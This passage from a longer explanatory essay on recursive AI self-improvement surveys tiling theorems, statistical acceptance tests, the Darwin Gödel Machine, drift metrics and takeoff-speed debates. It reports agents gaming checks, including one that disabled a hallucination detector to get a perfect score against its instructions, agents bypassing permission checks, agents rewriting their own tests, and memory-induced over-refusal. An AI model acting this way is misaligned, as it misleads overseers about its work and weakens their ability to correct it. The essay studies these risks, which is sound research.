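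Their own theorems start from a different decision rule, *updateless decision theory*. In one thought experiment, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it pays you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays, because that is worth $45 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses you $10. An agent that decides afresh at each moment would then refuse, so before the toss it has a motive to rewrite itself into one that pays. An agent that follows updateless decision theory has no such motive, because it already chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

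Demski and colleagues proved, in a preliminary sketch, that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know what its later decisions will be. The assumptions are demanding. A self-modification may change only one later decision and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also rate its own future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have picked it, and concede that it nearly assumes the foresight they wanted to do without. A redesigned successor would decide almost everything differently, so the theorem does not yet cover recursive self-improvement. An agent with no strict preference for a change may also be indifferent to it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent would refuse.

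*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, replaces the perfect self-assessment with errors whose average shrinks to zero as the agent learns. An error in judging the later choice then adds to the final result without being amplified. But the average can tend to zero even if the agent never stops making serious mistakes, for example if it makes one on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. That agent would make 20 serious mistakes in its first million rounds, and a single bad self-modification might be enough to ruin it.

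### What a statistical test can guarantee

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's rule of changing nothing without justification but replaces the proof with a statistical test. The mechanism freezes a candidate, compares it with the current system on fresh test cases, and installs it only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough.

How strong the evidence must be depends on a risk budget for the system's whole life. With a budget of 5%, one option is to allow the k-th test an error rate of 5%/(k(k+1)), which gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are. So if each test keeps to its own rate, the chance of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the score is at most 5%, even if the tests aren't independent. This is a much better guarantee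 than in the earlier calculations, where a fixed risk per revision made failure nearly certain over enough revisions.

In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and used the mechanism to test two updates. On 25,000 random test cases, the first update was right where the existing model was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the mechanism accepted it. The second update, trained from the newly accepted model, had looked 0.43 percentage points better during development. On fresh test cases, it was right where that model was wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so the mechanism kept the model it had.

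The mechanism also rejects real improvements. In one simulated setting with at most 512 observations per test, a modest improvement had a 29% chance of passing at an error rate of 5%, but less than a 5% chance at the rate for the tenth test. More data raises these chances. By Wu and colleagues' formula for a standard test, a 90% chance of accepting a true one-point improvement takes about 240,000 test cases on the first attempt and about 500,000 on the hundredth. The size of the improvement matters more than the number of attempts, since halving the improvement quadruples the number of cases needed. Wu and colleagues also proved that if the strength of the evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the expected number of changes the mechanism ever accepts is finite. Under a single lifetime budget, self-improvement therefore eventually stops unless the tests keep getting more powerful.

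It isn't clear that the strictness always helps. When the task was to tune a numerical program, a mechanism that accepted any change with a better score on eight sample problems let through at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The statistical Gödel machine let none through, but needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate for each change also let none through, with slightly fewer evaluations than the Gödel machine. In noisier simulations, the lifetime budget reduced errors compared with ordinary tests, but almost all the errors it prevented came from accepting changes with no effect, and the system ended up with lower scores.

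Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested two versions of Wu and colleagues' mechanism on language-model agents that edit their own instructions, memory and workflow. With only 200 validation examples per dataset, one version accepted no updates and the other accepted three of about 900 proposed. Their alternative, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad. It requires weaker evidence for each new update as the number of accepted updates grows.

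On average, 2.78% of the updates that TRUST accepted failed to improve the agent, compared with 45.59% for a greedy mechanism that accepted any higher score. The formal guarantee is much looser. Gao and colleagues allowed an expected 30% of accepted updates to be unacceptable, and counted an update as unacceptable only if it lowered performance by at least 10 percentage points, so a series of nine-point losses would not count. Researchers who study updates to medical software call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same test examples, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating from data how large it should be.

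More surprisingly, the greedy mechanism did nearly as well as TRUST in the end, with an average gain of 23.6 points against 24.8 across the six combinations of model and task, even though almost half the updates it accepted were no improvement. Later updates can make up for lost ability, but they may not restore lost corrigibility.

All these guarantees also concern an average score on a chosen set of tasks. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness on outside checks fell. Engineers could test for safety instead, for example by scoring how often a system obeys a shutdown command, but an average can hide rare disasters. A successor could score two points better overall but ignore shutdown commands in one situation in a million. A random sample of 25,000 cases has only about a 2.5% chance of including such a situation, and a single failure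 would hardly change the average. Wu and colleagues state that their result puts no limit on catastrophic losses. Their result also assumes that the test cases still represent the system's work, which gets harder to ensure as that work changes.

Wu and colleagues avoid the Löbian obstacle by preventing candidates from changing the evaluator, the test data or the record of the risk budget, so the system never has to certify its own evaluator. A statistical Gödel machine gives up the freedom Schmidhuber's machine had to rewrite its proof searcher, in exchange for a guarantee that people can actually compute.

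### Do the theorems apply to trained neural networks?

The designers of a Gödel machine write its goal into the axioms, but nobody writes down the goals of a trained neural network. Developers have the network's complete program, in the form of billions of numbers, so in principle someone could prove theorems about its outputs. But they don't know how to formally state the properties they care about, such as that the network never deceives its overseers, so they have no theorem to prove. A neural network also doesn't approve successors by searching for proofs from fixed axioms, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly constrain it.

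Some researchers still think the theorems identify a real requirement. Anyone who approves a successor without being able to check all its future decisions is relying on the successor's judgement, and that judgement can't be used to justify itself. The same circularity can arise without formal logic. If a language model reviews the training plan for its replacement but can't recognise a certain kind of subtle sabotage in code, it will miss that sabotage in the plan, and asking it whether its reviews are reliable won't help. Demski and colleagues see the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI system as another form of this problem, perhaps a more important one. They acknowledge, however, that such theorems are still far from being a source of significant practical advice.

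Others think that evidence short of proof is enough. People predict their own behaviour, change their minds and train their replacements without first proving that their reasoning is sound, and engineers certify aircraft wings without a proof that mathematics is consistent. Someone can believe without contradiction that she is usually right about arithmetic, because "usually" leaves room for error. A system may also become far more capable while its learning procedure, or at least the test for accepting changes, stays fixed and under human control. In that case the hardest self-reference problems might never come up.

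This second view seems right about the logic. The Löbian obstacle stops an agent that requires proof, and developers can build successors without requiring it. But the first view is still right that the system needs a judge that it can't rewrite and whose blind spots it doesn't share. A fixed statistical test meets at most the first of these requirements.

Evidence short of proof would also take a great many trials to collect. If a process has gone through n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Developers would therefore need some 30,000 clean trials to show that the total risk across 100 revisions is under 1%, and about 300 million to show the same for a million revisions. Nobody has such evidence about goals or corrigibility. Pu and colleagues found that research on systems that revise their own improvement mechanisms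 has focused more on gains in ability than on whether safeguards and human control survive. Without a proof, developers would have to limit how many revisions a system makes between outside checks and stay able to reverse bad ones.

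## What have self-modifying systems shown in experiments?

If nobody can prove that a change is safe, the alternative is to try it and measure the result. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system that does this. Like Schmidhuber's machine, it rewrites its own code, but it evaluates each rewrite with test scores instead of proofs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

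The system starts with a single coding agent. This consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a short Python program that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent can rewrite the program but not the model. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chances and having many offspring lowers them, but no agent's chance is zero.
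2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tries the resulting child on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents helped on one benchmark. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their own parents. A mechanism that accepts only improvements, like the statistical Gödel machine, would have discarded both.

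Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes were ones a human engineer might make. For example, the agents learned to replace a single piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best.

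The improvements carried over to other models. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The improvements carried over unevenly between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, but the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20%.

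Some of the apparent gain was probably luck. The search used 50 Polyglot tasks. The best agent scored 38% on those tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Nearly a third of the gain therefore disappeared when Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on more tasks, which is expected when a search picks the highest scorer from many candidates.

### Did it get better at improving itself?

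An agent could get better at coding without getting better at self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two improve together in their system, because changing the agent is a coding task. To check, they ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. That version's scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is reasonable evidence that the later agents were better than the first one at making improvements.

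However, the agents could rewrite only part of the update mechanism. They changed the code that proposed improvements, while the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the tests stayed fixed.

In another experiment, a score rose without the improvement it was supposed to measure. The model sometimes reported using a tool it had never run when its input was very long. Zhang and colleagues gave the system 150 rounds to fix this and scored each agent on how well it avoided the fault. One agent partly fixed it and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes without fixing the fault. Its changes had disabled the check, even though its instructions prohibited such changes.

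The agents in this experiment couldn't see the scoring code. Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was more common when agents could see it, so hiding the code reduced cheating but didn't prevent it. A mechanism that installed the highest scorer would have installed the agent that cheated instead of the one that had made real progress.

Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored their changes, and found no harmful behaviour in those runs. But the main experiments selected agents for coding ability, and a coding benchmark wouldn't detect that an agent had become less willing to accept correction.

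### Systems that revise their improver

Later systems have made more of the update mechanism open to change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes how the search picks parent agents. It rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform, because an agent that scores well may still be a poor starting point for further improvements.

Hyperagents has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) identifies the meta-agent's ability to rewrite itself as the advance over the Darwin Gödel Machine. To test whether a revised meta-agent was better at improving agents, the Hyperagents researchers moved it to a new kind of task, stopped it from changing further, and measured how much it could improve new task agents.

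Evo² trains the model that proposes changes, but not the model that does the tasks. MASS retrains a model and revises its workflows. The updated model then does the tasks, proposes the next changes and judges the results. Pu and colleagues compare several of these systems, along with SICA, a self-improving coding agent from 2025.

| System | What changed | What stayed fixed | Length | Compared with |
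|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's code, prompts and tools | Model, rule for choosing parents | 15 self-edits | Its own earlier versions |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code | Model, archive, rule for choosing parents, tests | 80 rounds | Versions with a fixed improver or no archive |
| Hyperagents | Code of the task agent and meta-agent | Model | 100 rounds | A version with a fixed meta-agent |
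| Evo² | Agent's code, and the weights of the model proposing changes | Model doing the tasks, search procedure | Total not reported | The same search with an untrained proposer |
| MASS | Workflows and model weights | Outer loop | 2 cycles | The model before training |

SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, a slightly larger gain than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. But nobody ran it with a fixed improver, so we can't tell from its gain whether the later versions were better at improving themselves. Pu and colleagues consider Hyperagents and Evo² the strongest evidence that a revised improver helps, because both experiments isolate its contribution. However, the figures for Evo² exclude the resources used to train the proposer.

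Controlled comparisons are rare. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 studies of self-improvement and found that only 32% compared the system with an alternative that had the same budget, and 18% included a control that got no useful feedback. According to Pu and colleagues, among the studies that call their work recursive self-improvement, 26 claim a better improver, but only four of those tested the old and new improvers from the same starting point with the same resources.

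Budgets matter because a system that makes more proposals can seem to have become better at finding improvements, even if its ideas are no better than before. If each proposal has a 5% chance of being a big improvement, 20 proposals have a 64% chance of including at least one, and 40 have an 87% chance. Pu and colleagues cite research in which evolving agents lost their advantage over simple search once both had similar feedback and computing budgets.

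There is even less evidence from robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found studies in which robots improved their behaviour and even their learning procedures, but none that isolated a gain due to recursion. Every trial on a robot takes time and causes wear, and restoring the old software doesn't undo physical damage, such as a broken gripper.

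### What a frozen model leaves out

In most of these experiments the underlying model is frozen, which limits how far the gains can go. Better tools help a model use abilities it already has. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that newer models need less elaborate code around them to do well on coding benchmarks.

A frozen model may also make self-modification look safer than it would be if the model changed too. Training largely determines what a model refuses to do and how it responds to correction. If every generation runs on the same model, each starts with the same dispositions, so the experiment holds constant much of what a safe design has to preserve. Researchers can also read a change to a Python program line by line, which they can't do with a change to billions of weights.

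Retraining can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it to. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B became more willing to comply with harmful requests after one training pass through a set of harmless examples. The experiment didn't test whether repeated retraining would weaken safety further.

### Measuring drift with SAHOO

*SAHOO*, from March 2026, tries to measure drift directly. Its Goal Drift Index compares a system's current answers with those of the original system, rather than the previous version, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed. The index is a weighted sum of four measures:

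*drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × wording*

The meaning measure converts the old and new answers into vectors (lists of numbers) and calculates how much their directions differ. The distribution measure tracks how far the recent answers, as a group, have moved from the original ones. The structure measure covers features such as length and number of lines, and the wording measure compares how often each word or word fragment appears. People labelled examples of drift in a small calibration set of 18 tasks with three cycles each, and the researchers used these labels to set the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44.

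They then ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on three types of task, with 63 tasks of each type and up to 20 cycles per task. In each cycle, the system evaluated the model's answer and used the faults it found to write a prompt for the next attempt.

| Task type | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
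| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The truthfulness tasks had the smallest gain in quality, the most drift and all the rule violations, more than half of which were fabrications. *SAHOO* suggests that the model may have become more likely to make things up as its answers became more fluent. Quality rose with little drift in the first cycle, but by the second or third, each improvement came with noticeably more drift.

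Average drift stayed below the threshold for every task type, but individual tasks varied a lot. The standard deviation was about 0.12, so a truthfulness task one standard deviation above the average would have a drift of 0.47, which is over the threshold.

It is also doubtful that the index measures drift in goals. A correct answer should differ in meaning from the wrong one it replaces, so an improvement of this kind raises the index, while a harmful change might barely affect it. Suppose a revision switches off a security check by adding one line to a long program, and each of the four measures comes out at 0.05. The index would then also be 0.05. Even a complete reversal of meaning would add only 0.38, so the measure of meaning can't set off the alarm by itself. SAHOO checks separately for breaches of explicit rules, but those checks would miss a harmful change that no rule covers.

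The cycles don't retrain the model either. They are closer to repeated revision of an answer than to a system building its successor. Each of the 189 tasks starts again from the original model, so there are many short chains of revisions and no long one. *SAHOO* counts 3,780 cycles in total. Even if all of them had been independent and none had failed, the failure rate could still be about 0.08% per cycle. At that rate, at least one failure in 1,000 cycles would be more likely than not.

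*SAHOO* also gives conflicting figures for how often the systems settled down, with the share of tasks that converged listed as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The researchers didn't run the same tasks without safeguards, so the results don't show how much drift the safeguards prevented. The experiment does show that people can monitor certain changes over a few cycles and notice when quality gains start to come with more drift, but it doesn't show that a system's goals would survive a long series of redesigns.

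### How agents become less safe by learning

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2025) use the word "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own learning changes it in unwanted ways. They studied agents that update their model, memory, tools or workflows, and Pu and colleagues report that safety declined in some cases of each kind. Shao and colleagues also tested repairs, but with different set-ups from the ones they used to measure performance, so their results don't show whether a repaired agent could keep improving and stay safe.

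Gong and colleagues explain how this can happen without an attacker. Two coding agents might each get round a permission check to finish a repair. One keeps no record of how it did so, so the mistake isn't passed on. The other saves the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses it again in later work, and a model trained on that work may learn it too.

Memory alone can change how safely an agent behaves. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues kept a GPT-4o web agent's weights fixed and varied the past experiences it could consult. Records of harmless tasks it had completed successfully made the agent more likely to take unsafe actions. Records of refusals made unsafe actions less common, but also led the agent to refuse more legitimate requests. Freezing a model's weights is therefore only partial protection, because changes in memory can still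 make the agent less safe.

SEABench, a 2026 benchmark, compares personal assistants that adapt to their users with assistants that don't. It traced later safety and privacy failures back to adaptations that were useful at the time. Because SEABench actively searched for such failures, its results show that they can happen but not how common they are.

Self-improvement can also make a system safer if the update mechanism selects for safety. SIGMA had a model write its own safety exercises and marking criteria, then trained the model using its own judgements. After one round, the model did better on safety tests and kept its general ability. Another system, ReSI, selects the candidate with the largest safety gain from those that remain about as helpful as the original model. It completed one to three such rounds on each of four models. These results are encouraging, though these sequences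 of rounds are even shorter than SAHOO's.

### When the test changes along with the system

Selecting for safety works only as long as the safety test remains reliable. Pu and colleagues describe several experiments in which tests became less reliable because the system helped write or revise them. Guo and colleagues studied agents that rewrote both their own methods and the tests of those methods. The agents kept scoring well on their own tests while their performance on sealed outside tests got worse. Using outside tests to decide which changes to accept reduced the damage.

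In another experiment, a system revised its skills and its evaluator together. When the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one of the evaluator's measures became useless because it passed almost every report. A separate measure of the system's skill still improved, so the system had made some real progress. Systems that set their own problems can fail in a similar way, with the part that sets the problems and the part that solves them increasingly agreeing on wrong answers.

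One remedy is to keep frozen copies of earlier systems and score them on both the old and new tests. If an unchanged system scores higher on the new test, the test has become easier. If it scores lower, the new test may be detecting real faults that the old one missed, or it may be wrong, and researchers still need an independent standard to tell which.

Fixed tests can also miss many changes in behaviour. In an experiment on a coding agent, the tests that came with the agent's code rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed its behaviour. Cheng and colleagues searched for a better set of tests and found one that rejected 59.9% of these revisions, while wrongly rejecting 4% of harmless ones.

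### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

A self-improving system will keep meeting situations that its training didn't cover, if only because its abilities keep growing. In those situations it may still act capably but not pursue the goal its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a game, then moved the coin. The agent could still find its way through the level, but it often went straight past the coin.

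Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that some alignment training does carry over to very different situations. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

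Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, because it improved scores on the test but not results on separate audits. Any update mechanism that relies on a fixed set of safety tests could have the same problem, since a successor could learn to pass the tests without becoming safer elsewhere.

Jack Lindsey was less hopeful in a December 2026 statement of priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since some kinds of training can generalize well even if most don't.

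For recursive self-improvement, alignment training would have to keep working as the system took on new tasks and after it had trained a successor. Kutasov and colleagues tested the effects of training that people had designed. Their experiments don't show whether a model would pass those effects on to a successor through training it designed itself.

### What no experiment has tested

No experiment has yet combined many cycles, retrained weights and a changing update mechanism. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents ran for many cycles, but with frozen models. MASS comes closest to combining all three, since the retrained model then proposes and judges the next changes. But it ran for only two cycles, its outer loop stayed fixed, and its design can't separate the effect of a model that is better at making improvements from that of a model that is simply better at the tasks.

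Separate experiments on each part can't fill this gap, because each part makes the others harder to check. For example, overseers of a retrained model have to rely more on tests, and a revised update mechanism can make those tests outdated.

Pu and colleagues propose giving one copy of a system the old update mechanism and another copy the revised one. Both would have the same tasks and budget, and an independent group would test their successors for ability, safety and response to correction. The group would also test the versions in between. If an intermediate version leaked private data, for example, the whole run would count as a failure, even if the first and last versions passed every test.

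Researchers would also have to order the systems to stop at various points, including after the systems had handed work to other agents, and check that everything stopped.

One obstacle is the time and computing power these experiments need. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues left out retraining and kept the search procedure fixed to limit the computing power needed. They estimate that letting the system also revise that procedure could take exponentially more computing power to achieve the same gains.

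## Could one discovery make self-improvement work?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains soon tapered off when its original agent had to write every change. Later agents were better at making improvements, but nobody has shown a system whose improvements keep leading to further improvements indefinitely. A single discovery might make that possible, but whether it could also make such a system safe is a separate question.

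Suppose each gain in ability makes possible another gain k times as large. If k is 0.5, as in the halving series described earlier, the gains add up to twice the first one. At 0.9 the total is ten times the first gain, at 0.99 it is a hundred times, and at 1 the total grows without limit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky described the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a system gains by using its current ability to improve itself. He had argued in 2008 that a self-improving AI would probably either stall or improve explosively, since steady growth would need a very particular rate of diminishing returns.

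A small advance could therefore be enough to make self-improvement sustain itself, for example by raising k from 0.99 to 1.01. But at 0.99 the loop would already multiply each gain a hundredfold, so people would have had plenty of warning. A discovery that took k from 0.2, where self-improvement adds only a quarter to each gain, to above 1 in one step would be far more dramatic.

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) distinguishes a jump on the way to human-level AI, caused by a new insight, architecture or increase in scale, from a later jump caused by recursive self-improvement. People who expect one decisive discovery usually have the earlier jump in mind and think rapid self-improvement would follow from it.

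### Does intelligence rest on one algorithm?

If intelligence depends on one fairly simple algorithm, someone could find it in a single, enormous step. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, gives some reasons to think it does. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, and the mental skills needed to play Go might be most of what many other kinds of thinking require. Some people suspect that deep learning is already that algorithm, in which case the main discovery has been made and the remaining work is mostly on hardware and adjustments.

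Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks such a discovery is still ahead. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer of about 100 million similar units, as more or less a single learning algorithm. The genome has to specify the cortex's whole design, yet people have used it, without any redesign, to develop farming, science and rockets. Researchers have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation of much practical use, so he concludes that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered.

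Byrnes guesses that once such a system did anything clearly impressive, reaching superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. He expects this to happen within two years, and possibly within a single training run. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario, the same gap takes millions of person-years. His reason is that language models learn by imitating human writing, which gives them useful abilities early but, he thinks, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Most of the work would go into getting it to do anything impressive, and the same process that brought it to human level would then take it further.

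Byrnes gives self-improvement a smaller role than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky stressed how much better than people an AI could be at AI research. Byrnes replies that an AI that good at research would already have the general competence that makes it superintelligent, so self-improvement would only shorten the final stage of development.

The cortex shows that a compact design can learn to do science, but it is weaker evidence that the design is simple. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and even 1% of that is far more than the code that defines a language model's architecture, so the design could contain many separate tricks.

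One objection to the idea that a far better algorithm exists is that nobody has found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in potentially lucrative technologies are rare, but notes that people took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the study of cause and effect, where confusion lasted for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Byrnes expects people to find the missing algorithm, using language models as research aids, much as they use software libraries. If AI systems find it instead, the discovery will be a step in a self-improvement loop already under way.

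### A part that nothing works without

Intelligence could arrive suddenly even if it is complicated, because a system might do little until its last part is in place. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls this the "missing gears" case.

Single advances have sometimes produced sudden jumps in performance. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, over a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT by weight to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a bomb with half that mass wouldn't produce half the explosion.

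The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is perhaps a better guide to AI. It was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, although aircraft had not suddenly improved that year. Planes had been getting faster for over a decade, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing.

Self-improvement could have a similar threshold. An AI might write excellent code but be unable to tell which of its changes are worth keeping. Its coding could get better for years without enabling it to improve itself. A modest advance in judgement would then immediately let it use all that coding skill to improve itself.

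One discovery could make self-improvement work only if the missing part is indispensable, has no crude version, and can't be replaced by people. At present, people often can fill in. Engineers choose the tests and judge the results, so an AI's coding skill already speeds up research before its own judgement is any good. AI Impacts makes a similar point about cars, where computers helped human drivers navigate long before computers could drive. Automating the last human step could still speed up research a lot. If a round of research takes ten days and nine of them are spent waiting for people, removing the wait makes it ten times as fast.

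### What does the gap between humans and apes show?

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, but only humans have built a space station. Yudkowsky took this as modest evidence of a critical threshold in general intelligence. Another version of the argument focuses on brain size. If a brain a few times larger made such a difference, a few times more hardware might do the same for an AI.

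Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. Chimpanzees' success depended very little on technology or on building up a culture, so there was little selection for either, and simple changes could easily have made chimpanzees much better at both. AI developers are looking for those abilities and would probably find the easy improvements along the way. AI Impacts adds that someone aiming for human-like success could have produced a chimp-sized brain that was human-like but somewhat worse.

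Our success may also owe more to groups than to individuals. A species that forgets skills as fast as it invents them makes no lasting progress. A small improvement in language or teaching could let invention outpace forgetting, and knowledge would then accumulate for as long as the species lasted. That would be a case of a modest biological change pushing k past 1, and I. J. Good's argument depends on something like it. But even then, our species existed for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. Today's AI systems also start with much of human culture in their training data, so they can't repeat the gain that came from acquiring it.

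Evolution could build the human brain only through changes that were mostly useful when they arose, which suggests that partial versions work. Engineers might take a different route. Someone copying a steam engine might assemble it in an order that leaves it useless until the last part is added, even though its inventors had a working engine at every stage.

### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled.

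| What AI Impacts found | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Jumps of at least 10 years | 88 |
| Events that caused those jumps | 63 |
| Events that caused a jump of at least 100 years from a clear earlier trend | 10 |

More than half the trends had a jump, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain one, so the figures are a loose upper bound for technology in general. Many of the jumps also departed from trends so patchy that it was hard to say what anyone should have expected.

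Large, clear jumps occurred at a rate of one per thousand years in an average trend, but they were so large that they accounted for 14% of all progress. The 14% figure is the better guide to whether AI will pass a particular level during a jump, such as the level at which self-improvement can sustain itself. That figure is low, and probably an overestimate given how AI Impacts chose the trends, but it isn't negligible.

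Jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Nuclear weapons jumped ahead by about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight, but did not clearly jump in explosive power per dollar. A system's overall ability to do AI research is a broad measure, so there is some reason to expect it to improve more smoothly.

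Grace's findings on rates of progress are more favourable to the idea of one decisive discovery. In 15 of the trends the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. After researchers discovered a new class of superconductors in the 1980s, the annual rise in the record temperature for superconduction went from 0.41 degrees to 5.7. For self-improvement, a lasting change in the rate matters more than the size of the initial jump, and history has more examples of such changes than the count of ten great events suggests.

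### Would AI be an exception?

A low base rate settles little if AI is an unusual technology. AI Impacts went through the arguments that it is and found none of them convincing, though it regards the question as open. To the idea of a single algorithm, it replies that people have invented many simple things and that jumps are rare all the same. It has replies to several other arguments too:

| Argument for a jump | Reply |
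|---|---|
| A feedback loop will speed up progress | Such loops are common and very rarely come to dominate |
| Developers can run many copies of the first human-level AI | The copies would replace slightly worse programs, which also ran in many copies |
| The first AI of a new kind may start at a high level | If the level mattered, earlier technology would already have made progress on some broader measure of it |
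| An AI that matches people at their best skills will far exceed them at others | People can use the stronger skills earlier, by working with the AI |
| AI may become far more valuable on passing some threshold | Developers will spend more to get there, which offsets much of the gain |
| AI will suddenly start to out-compete people | People and tasks vary, so there is no single point at which this happens |

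Most of these replies seem right, though limited. Running more copies, for example, magnifies a jump that has already happened but is unlikely to cause one. The reply about valuable thresholds is weaker because it holds only if developers know the threshold is there. They wouldn't spend extra money to reach the point where self-improvement takes off if they had no idea how close it was.

Christiano expects gradual progress because people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before they can build a good one. Most technologies combine many small inventions, and leaving one out tends to make the result worse but not useless. Before there is an AI that makes research ten times as fast, there should be one that makes it twice as fast, and before that, one that saves each researcher an hour a day. Progress could still become explosive, but it would already be speeding up before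 AI reached human level.

The pattern can fail when few people are working on a problem, as with early aircraft. Many people work on language models, but few may be working on Byrnes's missing algorithm, which he expects to come from researchers experimenting with small models.

Byrnes also replies to Christiano that gradual progress needs a bottleneck, something that lets the new kind of system do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that would be. One candidate is efficiency, since the first working version might need a thousand times as much computing power as the brain's own algorithm. Developers would then run it in huge data centres, perhaps combined with language models, long before anyone could train it on a gaming computer. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*,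 estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a thousandfold saving, or ten halvings, would take nearly seven years, although AI researchers might achieve it faster.

Those data centres could also make the change more abrupt. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that AI companies spent most of the present era scaling up, so a new approach could use existing hardware. It also suggests that companies won't risk switching to a new approach while making language models larger keeps improving them. If so, they are most likely to switch just after progress has stalled, when a sudden improvement would be easiest to see.

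### Counting the breakthroughs that remain

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, treats part of this dispute as a question of how many breakthroughs are still needed for human-level AI. It assumes that they are all about the same size, so if N remain, the last one closes 1/N of the gap. The right-hand column below assumes that the gap is 20 years of progress at the current rate.

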